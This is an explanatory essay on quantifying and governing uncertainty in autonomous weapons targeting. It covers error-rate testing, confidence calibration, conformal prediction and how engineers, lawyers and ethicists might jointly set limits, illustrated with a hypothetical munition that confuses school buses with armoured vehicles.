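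Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once jamming cuts the link to a drone, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. The wreckage shows that investigators can sometimes recover the software, but they would also need the camera images to reconstruct the drone's choice of target. Before the attack, a reviewer would have asked why a propane tank at a petrol station was a military objective, how well the drone could steer between buildings, and what it would do if it couldn't reach its target. The Russian operators needed those answers at least as much as they needed to know how the drone recognised a propane tank.

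## Putting uncertainty into numbers

Engineers can measure some of the uncertainty about a weapon, which gives reviewers figures for questions such as how often it would confuse one kind of object with another. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor who used to advise the US State Department, separates several layers of uncertainty. The weapon may misidentify its target, its behaviour may change if it keeps learning after activation, and the commander may not know when or where it will strike. A munition that searches for tanks for 24 hours over 100 square miles might find one in an open field or on a city street, with very different consequences for civilians.

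Engineers can measure a weapon's misidentification rate on a test range. If the weapon learns, the result holds only for the version they tested. Testing the weapon alone cannot measure the uncertainty about when and where it will strike, because that depends at least as much on traffic, weather and the enemy as on the weapon.

### A munition that confuses buses with armoured vehicles

Trumbull imagines a munition that loiters over an area and dives into enemy armoured vehicles. In tests it recognises 99% of them, but it mistakes 10% of school buses for armoured vehicles. The danger from these errors depends on how many of each it encounters. In the invented case below, 10 armoured vehicles are in view, and the army has a munition for every detection.

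| | With 30 buses in view | With 1 bus in view |
|---|---|---|
| Expected strikes on armoured vehicles | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Expected strikes on buses | 3 | 0.1 |
| Buses as a share of all strikes | 23% | 1% |
| Vehicles classified correctly | 92% | 98% |

If A is the number of armoured vehicles, B the number of buses, r the recognition rate and f the rate of mistakes about buses, then

share of strikes that hit buses = B × f / (A × r + B × f)

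The munition is the same in both columns. The change in traffic alone reduces the share of strikes on buses from nearly a quarter to one in a hundred.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the risk of hitting a bus. If there are also 960 cars that the munition never mistakes for anything else, it classifies 99.7% of the 1,000 vehicles correctly but still hits three buses on average. A manufacturer could therefore raise the accuracy figure just by testing on more cars.

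Trumbull would reduce the danger by launching at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and by keeping the munition at least 500 feet from schools, where buses usually park. In a built-up area, the operator could also choose a smaller warhead. The limits on time and place might well reduce the number of buses the munition encounters from 30 to one, but that depends on an assumption about how people use buses. In a war, people may use school buses to evacuate a town, possibly after dark. The 10% error rate may also have come from daytime tests, and a bus with a warm engine could look quite different to a heat-sensing camera at night.

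A small expected number can also mislead. If each mission has a one in ten chance of hitting a bus, the expected number of strikes on buses is 0.1 per mission, but an army that flies 100 such missions should expect to hit ten. The chance could be higher if the munition circles for hours and looks at the same bus repeatedly. If each look carried an independent 10% risk, ten looks would carry a 65% risk. Repeated looks at one bus are probably not fully independent, but a tester still has to state whether an error rate is per look, per vehicle or per mission.

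### What a test without errors can prove

Imagine that the developers improve the munition and it then attacks no buses in n trials. This doesn't prove that it never would. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can set a 95% upper bound by finding the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

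By the statistical rule of three, 300 trials without an error support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the more exact requirements as 299 and about 2,995 trials. Engineers have long used zero-failure testing on mechanical and electrical devices, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies it to programs that sort things into two categories.

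The same arithmetic shows how little a short test can detect. A munition that attacks one bus in every 1,000 would get through 300 trials without an error about 74% of the time. If testers see one error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n. Estimating a rate can also take more trials than showing that it is low. By the formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), the number of randomly chosen trials needed is

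n ≥ (z/d)² × p̂

where p̂ is the measured failure rate, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,540 trials.

These bounds hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Successive frames of a video are nearly the same picture, so they are not independent trials. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used a European military collection of 3,316 frames from 80 videos. If a recogniser made no errors of a given kind on any of these frames, counting every frame as a trial would give a bound of 0.09%, while counting each video as one trial would give 3.7%, about 40 times higher. The right figure lies between the two, and is probably nearer 3.7% if each video shows the same few vehicles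 on the same ground. Only 13 of the videos were filmed from the air, all at one site in France, so they could provide very little evidence about an aerial munition's rare mistakes.

Testers can also invalidate a bound by trying several versions and reporting only the best. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes a model that identifies military vehicles in the MSTAR radar images. Five versions saved during one training run scored between 92.6% and 98.2%, with a mean of 95.8%. The paper warns that the best version's score may not carry over to new data, even data of the same kind. An army should therefore choose the version first and then test it on images that were not used to choose it.

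Limits on use reduce the amount of testing needed. If the expected number of bus strikes must stay below 0.01 per mission, a munition that meets 30 buses needs an error rate below one in 3,000. Supporting that rate takes about 9,000 error-free trials. If the munition meets only one bus, a rate of 1% is low enough, and 300 error-free trials will do. A commander who can confidently keep the munition away from buses therefore saves the developers thousands of tests. But the commander's count of buses then needs evidence too, because meeting ten buses instead of one makes the expected harm ten times greater.

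### What recent tests have measured

Published results on military and aerial recognition rarely include the figures needed for this arithmetic. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of freely available detectors, none trained on military pictures. Their measure was average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. The best detector scored 29.3% overall, counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. On small objects seen from the air, no detector scored above 10% on a stricter version of the measure.

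These scores don't show what a purpose-built weapon could do. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Some detectors also scored lower because the box they drew around a tank left out its gun barrel, which hardly matters if the aim is only to find the tank. A more serious limitation for the munition that hits buses is that the researchers had to merge tanks, lorries, cars and buses into one class, "vehicle", so a detector could score perfectly without being able to tell a bus from a tank. Liezenga and colleagues say that what counts as reasonable performance in a military setting is an open question, and that the answer depends heavily on context.

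Training on the right images gives much higher figures, but they tend to fall when conditions change. *YOLOatr* (2025) reports 98% for a system that recognises vehicles in thermal images at distances similar to those in its training data, but 85.5% at different distances. It doesn't analyse accuracy together with the false alarm rate, which a commander would most want to know. Radar has similar problems. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reports that radar images are highly sensitive to the sensor, its resolution and the viewing angle. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) tests a newer radar-image model on twelve datasets, but acknowledges that it has not yet established how the model copes with a change of sensor, or directly tested whether the model's confidence can be trusted.

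Trumbull warns that a weapon trained on synthetic data may behave slightly differently in the field. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), a radar recogniser trained on the output of two simulators got 87.9% of its test images right. Training on only one simulator gave 80.6% or 86.4%, so the choice of simulator changed accuracy by nearly six points. In many of its remaining errors, the recogniser trained on both simulators confused two Soviet-designed tanks, the T-62 and the T-72. Counting both as "main battle tank" raises its accuracy to 92.1%.

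An accuracy figure gives the same weight to mistaking one enemy tank for another, which makes no difference to civilians, and mistaking a bus for a tank, which could kill a class of children. A more useful report would list, for each kind of civilian object, how many examples the testers showed the weapon and how many it would have attacked.

### Whether the weapon's confidence means anything

The figures so far describe a weapon's record over many vehicles. A recogniser's score for a single vehicle can be read as a probability only if the recogniser is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 84% of the time when its score is 0.84. Lane (2025) counts 82 major measures of miscalibration in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. A common one groups predictions by score and averages the gap between each group's score and the share of its predictions that were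 right.

Engineers can often improve calibration without retraining the network. In temperature scaling, they divide all the raw scores by one number, T, before turning them into shares. With raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for bus, a T of 2 lowers the tank's share from 0.84 to 0.63. The network still ranks "tank" first, but with a threshold of 0.8 the weapon would no longer strike. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled pictures, so it becomes less reliable the more the battlefield differs from those pictures.

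A change in the mix of traffic can undo calibration, even if every vehicle looks exactly as it did in testing. Suppose the test set contained equal numbers of tanks and lorries, and 84% of the vehicles that scored 0.84 were tanks. Among vehicles with that score, there were 0.84/0.16 = 5.25 tanks for every lorry. On a road with 20 lorries for every tank, that ratio falls to 5.25/20, or about 0.26, and the chance that such a vehicle is a tank drops to 21%, although the display still shows 0.84.

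*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that detectors may also become overconfident or underconfident when the images change, by amounts that vary with the class and size of the object. They are difficult to recalibrate without labelled examples from the new place. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested calibration methods for self-driving cars on deliberately corrupted sensor data and found that the usual corrections did little better than no correction, while methods that also accounted for how unusual an input was did better.

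Small targets are particularly difficult for aerial weapons. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) examined infrared drone images in which the targets, people, took up 0.09% of the picture on average. One calibration method made the detector's confidence less reliable. The method judged a detection by how much the predicted box overlapped the true one, and when a target is that small, a shift of a few pixels can remove nearly all the overlap. It therefore treated detections that were visibly on a person as wrong. Using a measure that tolerated small shifts reduced the error.

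A detector can also have well-calibrated confidence scores and still recognize objects poorly. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews research on driving in fog in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still got worse at locating objects. In fog, a weapon with well-calibrated scores might correctly give low confidence to nearly everything it detects. That would be good for civilians, as long as its designers had made it hold fire when confidence is low.

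### Objects outside the recogniser's categories

Calibration can't help much with an object that has no category, such as a combine harvester. Developers can add a separate check that rejects unfamiliar objects. The simplest version rejects anything whose highest share is low, on the assumption that unfamiliar objects get low shares. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), this version is hard to rely on because the range of possible unfamiliar objects is so large. The network reduces each picture to a list of numbers, and a better method rejects a picture if its list is far from the lists for every known category.

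*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) applied a method of this kind to radar recognition under jamming. The system accepted 99.75% of known targets and classified 96.29% of them correctly. It scored 90.53% on a standard measure of how well a system separates known from unknown targets. This means that when one target of each kind is picked at random, the system rates the known one as less familiar in nearly one pair in ten.

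None of those figures measures the share of unknown objects that the system would accept as targets. That share depends on where the designers set the limit, and a limit loose enough to accept 99.75% of known targets may also accept many unknown objects. A reviewer should ask for both acceptance rates, for known targets and for unknown objects. The check would also fail to reject a bus that looks enough like a tank to fall within the limit.

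### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Instead of a single label, a recogniser can give a set of labels that will contain the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction is a way of building such sets for any model, however opaque or badly calibrated. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps. Engineers take n labelled pictures that the network has not seen in training. For each one they compute a score s, which is one minus the share the network gave to the correct label, so a bad mistake has a high score. They choose an acceptable rate of failure, α, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off q is the score in position k, where

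k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a new picture x, the set contains every label y whose score is no higher than the cut-off:

C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q }

The guarantee is then

P(the correct label is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 pictures and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.70, the set includes every label with a share of at least 0.30. A vehicle with shares of 0.84 for tank, 0.11 for lorry and 0.04 for bus gets the set {tank}. One with 0.50 for tank and 0.45 for lorry gets {tank, lorry}. The designers could forbid a strike unless "tank" is the only label in the set.

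The guarantee works because the score of a new picture of the same kind as the 99 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses this fact about ranks to design warnings for test flights. The assumption that the pictures are of the same kind is called exchangeability, and it means that any order of the 100 pictures was equally likely. It fails if the old pictures are from June and the new one is from a snowfield, or if an enemy has designed the new picture to deceive the recogniser.

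Where the assumption holds, the method roughly meets its target. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) applied it to civilian aerial pictures of seven kinds of event, including fires, floods and traffic collisions. The target was 90%, and only 261 pictures were used to set the cut-off. Over 50 random divisions of the data, the sets contained the correct label about 90% of the time on average and held fewer than two labels on average. In one division, though, they contained the correct label only 83% of the time. Part of the variation between divisions came from using only 112 pictures for each test, but an army would have just one set of calibration pictures and could still be unlucky with it.

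In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction to quantify how reliably a landing system locates a runway from the air. The method suits this task well because nobody disguises civil runways to deceive aircraft.

For weapons, the greatest weakness is that the guarantee is an average over all pictures. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, write the average as

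overall coverage = Σ p(y) × coverage(y)

where p(y) is how common category y is, and coverage(y) is how often the set contains the right label for objects of that category. If buses make up 2% of traffic, the sets could omit "bus" every time a bus appears and still reach 90% overall, provided they cover 92% of everything else:

0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 0.92 ≈ 0.90

*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) notes that, in practice, standard methods tend to cover common categories too well and rare ones too little. If buses are rare, the guarantee given to the army could be true overall while every bus might still be at risk.

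Engineers can get a much more useful guarantee by computing a separate cut-off for each category, using only pictures of that category. If the weapon may strike only when the set is {tank}, and the sets for buses include "bus" at least 99.9% of the time, it will attack at most one bus in 1,000. But a guarantee of 99.9% requires at least 999 pictures of buses in suitable conditions. With fewer, the formula puts "bus" in every set, so the weapon never fires. This failure is safe, but an army might be tempted to switch the guarantee off. Even above that minimum, small samples can make the cut-offs very noisy and the sets too large to be useful, according to *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025).

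One compromise is to aim for a good average across categories, counting each equally however rare it is. With three categories, though, an average of 90% could still mean 100% for tanks and lorries and 70% for buses. Ding and colleagues also let users give some categories more weight. For a weapon, the weight on buses would be a judgement about the value of civilian safety, which a statistician shouldn't make alone.

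### "Doubt", "feasible" and "excessive"

The law of targeting specifies no error rates. Commanders must use judgement to apply terms such as "doubt", "feasible" and "excessive", and lawyers measure those judgements against what a reasonable commander would have decided. The law requires reasonable assessments made in good faith, based on information the commander has or reasonably should have. Trumbull stresses that it doesn't demand certainty or punish every mistake.

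Numbers can help make such judgements more rigorous, partly because the weapon's software already contains some. If it fires at a score of 0.8, somebody has decided how much doubt is too much, whether or not a lawyer was present. Unless the error rate is measured, the consequences of that decision stay hidden. Other people can also check written figures. If a commander predicts at most one strike on a bus in a hundred missions and there are four in the first ten, the prediction was clearly wrong, which would not have been clear if the commander had written only "low risk".

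In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2021) wants weapons reviews to be "systematic, expedient, and evaluable". She proposes a Bayesian approach, in which people or machines hold beliefs with explicit degrees of confidence and revise them as evidence arrives. Devitt distinguishes a justified belief from one that is merely true. A soldier who takes a man for a civilian because an aid agency is treating him may be right only by luck, since the agency treats fighters too. A drone that normally combines its camera's classification with intelligence and a human check might lack sufficient justification to strike once it has lost its radio link and must rely on its camera alone, even if the camera is right. The army would need an error rate for the camera alone, and shouldn't use the lower rate for all three checks together.

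Figures are particularly useful for comparing options. If keeping the munition away from schools cuts the expected strikes on buses from 3 to 0.1, and those on armoured vehicles only from 9.9 to 9.5, it is hard to see how a commander could reasonably refuse the restriction, provided it is practicable. This conclusion about feasible precautions doesn't require anyone to assign a value to a strike on a bus.

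The argument against such figures is that they suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The expected 0.1 strikes on buses came from multiplying a test result by a guess about traffic, but in a briefing it looks as reliable as the munition's measured weight. Some important quantities can't be meaningfully expressed as a rate. Devitt describes an enemy who feeds false data into a surveillance link that has always been reliable. The link's record is no guide to its reliability once someone starts tampering with it.

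"Excessive" is also hard to calculate because it compares civilian harm with military advantage, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Destroying the same tank may matter enormously during a breakthrough and hardly at all a week later. The 23% share of strikes on buses doesn't settle whether the harm is excessive, since it would be the same for full buses and empty ones. It also isn't clear that proportionality is the right rule here. Trumbull discusses night use mainly as a way to limit collateral damage, but if the munition dives at a bus, the bus is the object under attack, so the more immediate question is whether the army did enough to verify its targets.

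People can also come to treat a numerical limit as permission. US forces used to set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", an expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a more senior officer. The Pentagon had dropped the measure from its doctrine by 2018. The value did not define what was lawful, but an officer whose limit was ten might easily have come to think of nine deaths as acceptable. An error limit for an autonomous weapon could have the same effect if commanders treat a rate of 1% as an allowance and stop looking for ways to hit fewer buses.

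Both sides are right about different uses of numbers. Figures can rule out a weapon or a plan much more safely than they can approve one. If a munition attacks one bus in ten and the road is full of buses, a commander can decide not to launch it without an exact definition of "doubt". An error rate below 0.1% doesn't make an attack lawful, because the commander still has to consider what else is on the road and whether attacking the tank is worth the risk. Some error will always remain. In *Combat Code Compliance*, a thesis on AI and the law of targeting, Afina (2024) describes AI as inherently probabilistic.

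The false precision comes partly from how people write the figures down. "99% accurate" leaves out most of what matters. An uncertainty bound should state the error, its upper limit and the conditions: "attacks fewer than 1 in 100 school buses, with 95% confidence, by day, on dry roads, with this version of the software; untested in snow or at night". A commander who reads that before a night attack can see that the army has no error figure for those conditions.

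## How engineers, lawyers and ethicists can set the limits together

Engineers can use tests to establish a bound such as "attacks fewer than 1 in 100 school buses", but they have no special authority to decide whether other people should bear that risk. Lawyers and ethicists can help to decide that, provided they understand what the bound covers.

### What each group lacks alone

A lawyer's instruction that a munition must distinguish military objectives from civilian objects is too vague for a developer to build to, because it doesn't specify which objects to test the munition on, in what lighting, or how many mistakes are too many. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that there is no agreement on whether a "high level of certainty" about a target means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The right level also varies with the situation.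 A headquarters that chooses the time and place of a strike can verify its target more thoroughly than a patrol caught in an ambush, and nobody can list every situation in between.

Engineers may find that a munition attacks one lorry in 400, but they can't determine through more testing whether that rate is acceptable. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025), by a lecturer in engineering and an international lawyer, warns that developers may optimise systems for technical performance rather than compliance with the law.

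Ethicists can ask whether an army should accept a risk that the law permits. To answer, they need engineers and planners to tell them how large the risk is and who would bear it.

In the 2021 slides, Titus (then Miracchi) proposes an exchange in which roboticists work with ethicists, lawyers and policy experts to raise and refine questions about uncertainty. The answers give them concrete grounds for accepting or rejecting a claim that people control a weapon, and for comparing weapons.

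Refining the question together matters most. An ethicist might first ask whether a munition could hit a civilian vehicle, and an engineer would have to say that any munition could. After some discussion the question might become "How many of the lorries on a wet farm road would it attack in an hour?" Engineers can test that, and the answer could change a commander's decision. The ethicist probably wouldn't have thought of wet ground without the engineer, who might not have asked about lorries at all.

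### The 2022 robotics workshop

Titus chaired a workshop at a large robotics conference in Philadelphia in May 2022 to start this exchange. About 200 people registered, of whom about 60 came and 15 joined online. According to Koditschek and colleagues, the organisers hoped to found lasting working groups that would propose what robotics could contribute to governing autonomous weapons. The workshop produced talks, posters and a report, but not a specification that a developer could use.

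Ariel Conn presented a list of more than 60 challenges in ten categories. A research group at the standards body of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, drew up the list. Conn explained that nearly everyone in the UN talks agreed on the need for meaningful human control, but that the phrase is very hard to put into practical terms, let alone into code. People also use the same words for today's drones and for imagined machines with general intelligence, so two delegates can agree on a sentence about autonomy while thinking of quite different weapons.

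Ryan Gariepy, the chief technology officer of a robotics company, suggested that rules should require certain characteristics instead of prohibiting others, because it is easier to prove that a standard characteristic is present than that a forbidden one is absent. His reasoning fits what testing can show, since tests can support an upper limit on how often a munition attacks buses but can't prove that it never will.

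Participants in the group discussions repeatedly said that researchers need an incentive to report technical limits honestly. Ruzena Bajcsy, who founded the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, argued that roboticists know best what their machines can't do, so they must be clear about what doesn't work and avoid overselling. Sponsors have a duty to ask careful questions.

Honest reporting is probably the workshop's most important theme, because lawyers and ethicists can't set a sensible limit on a risk they don't know about. Appeals to conscience are unlikely to keep developers honest if the one with the most flattering report wins the contract.

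### From shared vocabulary to working documents

Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, presents a toolkit that gives developers, buyers, commanders and operators a common vocabulary for the law of armed conflict. Kwik starts from the fact that legal norms are abstract and their application depends on context. For example, Kwik asks whether an AI system that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers is unlawful if the army uses it in a desert.

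The toolkit sets out the legal norms, lists the variables that affect compliance with them, explains how to evaluate each variable, and shows how the variables relate to one another. One variable is the delay between a strike and users noticing its effects. If an army takes a week to learn that a munition hit a farm lorry, it may have launched dozens more in the meantime.

The part on relationships is likely to be the most useful because it marks some combinations of factors as dangerous or critically dangerous. A recogniser that relies on the ground may be manageable on its own, and so may a forecast of rain, but together they could be disastrous for lorry drivers. Reviewers who assess one factor at a time could approve both.

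When Kwik presented the toolkit in Brussels in June 2026, he asked the audience whether a defence ministry might be interested in using it. He planned to make it openly available in the last quarter of the year. Its usefulness in an actual weapons review is therefore still unproven.

Kwik works within ELSA Lab Defence, a Dutch public-private consortium that studies the ethical, legal and social aspects of military AI. Mondai's *ELSA-lab DEFENCE* describes the consortium's plan to become an independent adviser that tailors its recommendations to each case, since standard answers would soon be out of date. In November 2024 the consortium helped run a workshop on rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how soldiers may use force. The Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* reports that participants from several disciplines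 worked through a detailed case and concluded that armed forces need rules fitted to the context, thorough risk assessments, clear instructions and continuing training for operators.

Rules of engagement are a promising place to put technical findings because soldiers already have to follow them. If engineers discover that a target recogniser fails on wet ground, the military can give every unit the rule "do not release the weapon after rain" without creating a new institution or teaching soldiers machine learning.

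The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) compiles 54 sets of practices, covering a weapon's life from before development to retirement. The project drew on 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields, including Kwik, Wood, Puscas and Holland Michel. The paper recommends that, before development begins, decision-makers choose how much risk to accept, and it describes these choices as political. It also recommends that lawyers, ethicists and operators take part in testing along with technical specialists, and that systems be independently audited even where an ally has already tested them.

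Choosing the threshold early makes it harder to adjust the threshold to fit the weapon. A team that has spent three years on a munition that attacks 1 bus in 50 will be tempted to find reasons why that rate is acceptable. If a minister has already signed a limit of 1 in 500, the team has to explain why the munition exceeds it.

The project gives no values for such thresholds and leaves each organisation to decide how to apply the practices. It also notes that staff can reduce legal and ethical frameworks to a checklist "instrumentalised in support of delivery". Its own 54 recommendations could become such a checklist. They work better when the people who have to write a specification discuss them together than when one person fills them in as a form.

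Australia has come closer to producing documents that a project must fill in. Its *Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which Devitt wrote with colleagues after a large workshop in 2019, includes a checklist, a matrix for recording risks and their treatment, and a template for a legal and ethical assurance plan. Contractors would write that plan for projects above a certain level of risk. Researchers tried the method in 2021 on an envisioned command-and-control system. The trial showed that people could apply the method on paper, but not that the method would change a weapon already under contract.

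DARPA has funded two engineering programmes relevant to setting these limits. Its urban reconnaissance programme, URSA, explored whether drones, ground robots and other sensors could help troops tell hostile people from civilians in a city. The programme brought in legal and ethical advisers while engineers were still designing the system. ASIMOV, which began in 2024, aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it.

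A benchmark would let engineers compare systems, but someone has to choose its situations and decide what counts as a good response. Developers would also learn to do well on it without necessarily doing better elsewhere. DARPA funds research and doesn't field weapons, so one of the armed services would have to adopt the results before they could limit a real attack.

### Writing the law into the machine

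Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, consider a more ambitious form of cooperation. They outline a hypothetical targeting system that would carry out a commander's legal tests itself. Trained networks would interpret the sensor data and predict the results of each possible attack. A separate set of explicit rules, which people could read, would then accept or reject each option. For proportionality, the rule is

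expected civilian harm / expected military advantage ≤ p

where p is the highest ratio that the law would tolerate. To minimise harm, the system selects the option with the lowest ratio.

Suppose one attack has an expected harm of 1 and an advantage of 2, while another has a harm of 4 and an advantage of 10. The ratios of harm to advantage are 0.5 and 0.4, so a system that minimizes this ratio selects the second attack, which is expected to do four times as much harm to civilians. Kwik and colleagues note that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage, and a ratio is one way to express that. But the law requires attackers to take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, which isn't the same as minimizing the ratio. A lawyer would want to know whether the smaller attack would have been enough. An engineer might never think to ask that, and a lawyer who saw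 only a description in words might not notice the problem.

Separating the rules from the networks would help investigators see which tests an attack had passed. But the rules would still depend on the networks' outputs. If the recogniser mistook a bus for a tank on an empty road, the expected civilian harm would be recorded as zero, and the attack would pass the test whatever the value of p. To train the system, annotators would also have to score the military advantage and civilian harm in many sample outcomes. They would in effect be deciding how much a civilian life counts against military advantage, perhaps without knowing it.

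Kwik and colleagues present the design as an exploration. They have not built or verified it, and they do not claim that every part is feasible. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that developers can build safeguards for proportionality into such systems at all. Explicit rules are much more promising for exact limits, such as a boundary, a time limit or a maximum number of vehicles in view. A lawyer can read those rules and an engineer can test them.

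### One specification, line by line

Suppose an army wants to use the tank-hunting munition in the farming valley. The figures below are invented, and the right-hand column shows who should decide each line.

| Line | Entry | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Tanks only | Government, on legal and ethical advice |
| Limit on mistakes | At most 0.01 expected false engagements per mission | Lawyers and ethicists |
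| Civilian presence | 5 civilian vehicles in view | Mission planners |
| Permitted error rate | 0.01 / 5 = 0.2% per civilian vehicle | Engineers |
| Evidence | About 1,500 independent trials without an error | Testers |
| Conditions | Daylight, dry ground, this version of the software | Testers and legal reviewers |
| Instructions | What the operator reads before launch | Commander's staff and engineers |
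| Records | What the munition transmits during the search | Investigators and engineers |

If L is the limit per mission and N is the number of civilian vehicles, the permitted error rate is L/N. By the rule of three, the number of error-free trials needed for 95% confidence is about

n = 3N / L = 3 × 5 / 0.01 = 1,500

Only the value of L expresses how much risk the army will accept. Lawyers and ethicists can't derive it from a treaty, so they have to give reasons for it. An official with the authority to refuse the weapon should sign off on it. Everyone else can then do their work without settling the moral question again. For example, if testers find an error rate of 0.5%, they can report that the munition has failed without judging whether 0.5% is tolerable.

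Suppose the testers can manage only 300 suitable trials. Even if they see no errors, they can't claim an error rate below 1%. With five civilian vehicles in view, the army could expect up to 0.05 false engagements per mission, five times the limit. The planners would have to reduce the search area or time until they expected only one civilian vehicle. If traffic is steady and five vehicles pass in an hour, the search could last 12 minutes.

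The army could get round this limit by flying five 12-minute missions instead of one hour-long mission. Each would meet the limit, but together they would carry the same risk as the mission the specification had ruled out. Lawyers and ethicists therefore also need to set a limit for a whole day or operation. A planner is more likely than a lawyer to spot this loophole, which is a good reason for both to help choose the unit for the limit.

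Another option is for a person to confirm each target. The munition would then no longer be autonomous, and it would need a working radio link. The operator would also have to catch at least 80% of mistaken targets to reduce the number expected per mission from 0.05 to no more than 0.01.

Operators may not catch false targets, because participants in the robot experiments readily abandoned correct answers. Testers could check by inserting false targets into realistic exercises without warning. If operators caught 14 out of 14 independent false targets, that would support a catch rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence. A specification that says only "human confirms target" does not include this evidence.

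The planners' estimate of five civilian vehicles could also be too low. To guard against that, engineers could program the munition to end its search after it has detected five vehicles of any kind, including tanks. The weapon would then enforce the estimate as a limit, but it might stop searching before it found a tank. Planners would have to decide whether it was still worth launching.

The operator doesn't need to see this arithmetic. For the 12-minute version, the instructions might be: "Use only on the road between the bridge and the quarry, by day and on dry ground. Stop the search after 12 minutes. In tests the munition attacked fewer than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles. Nobody has tested it on combine harvesters. Abort if you see one, or if it starts to rain." The lawyers should read the final wording, because the operator will follow it and not the table.

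Besides the records any investigator would need, the munition should log how many vehicles it detected. Suppose the planners expected one civilian vehicle per mission, but logs from 20 missions show an average of three. With an error rate of up to 1%, the army may have been taking three times the agreed risk, and it can find this out before anyone dies. The file should also record who approved each line and what evidence they had, so an investigator doesn't have to rely on people's memories.

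### Bringing lawyers in before the purchase

A company may design a munition years before anyone writes such a specification. Sari and Evans describe this happening in Britain, where companies increasingly develop military AI with private money and then offer it to the government. States, but not companies, have a duty to review new weapons, so a drone built with private investment gets a formal legal review only when the state funds it or wants to buy it. By then the design may be almost finished.

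If the reviewer then finds a serious problem, the ministry has to pay for a redesign, accept restrictions that make the drone less useful, or abandon it. Sari and Evans expect calls to cut legal corners to grow as the armed forces' need for a weapon becomes more urgent. Claire Finkelstein, a professor of law and philosophy, argued at the 2022 workshop that restrictions on use typically come too late and do too little, so governments should consider restricting development as well.

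Companies often can't settle the legal questions themselves. Many British AI firms are small and have no lawyer on staff. Even a firm with good lawyers can't decide how Britain interprets its obligations. Yet in its main directive on military AI, the Ministry of Defence tells industry to obtain its own legal advice. In the directive's section on legal and ethical questions, Sari and Evans count nearly 50 paragraphs on ethics and only three on law.

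They want the government to decide what it thinks the law requires, turn that into detailed requirements for particular uses, and give companies a central team to consult early. The lawyers who already review weapons would be the natural choice for that team, but they have no mandate to advise industry in general and have little spare capacity.

Sari and Evans also want to keep law and ethics distinct. They discuss a training card from a toolkit that Britain's defence laboratory helped develop. On the card, a commander follows an AI system's recommendation based on flawed information about civilians, and the strike causes excessive harm. The card's commentary raises the question of whether the commander or the developers are responsible. Sari and Evans answer that a commander who relied on the system without understanding the reasons for its recommendation or considering other available information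 clearly broke the law, even if the developers might share moral blame. Treating the case as an ethical question can make a binding legal duty look like a matter of opinion.

Ethical principles can also cause confusion by seeming to require more than the law does. One of the ministry's principles requires staff to assess and justify an AI system's effects on people, including the people it targets. Sari and Evans ask whether soldiers would then need a special ethical justification for attacking enemy fighters whom the law already allows them to attack. A government may decide to require one, but it should do so knowingly.

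In the worked specification, the limit of 0.01 should therefore have two entries, one for the legal limit and one for the extra margin. The lawyers might advise that no reasonable commander would accept more than 0.02, given the other weapons available, and the ethicists might persuade the government to halve that to 0.01. In an emergency, a minister could waive the extra margin but not the legal limit. If the file contained only "0.01, approved by the legal and ethics board", nobody could tell which part a minister could waive.

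Lawyers and ethicists can write separate entries and still meet together, since they need the same test results and ethicists may notice a harm that the lawyers should have considered under the duty to take precautions. The bigger difficulty with Sari and Evans's proposal is that governments are unsure what the law requires of these systems, so detailed requirements issued now could be wrong. A government can reduce that risk by writing the requirements for one type of weapon in one type of setting, and revising them when the tests or the weapon change.

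### Secrecy and commercial pressure

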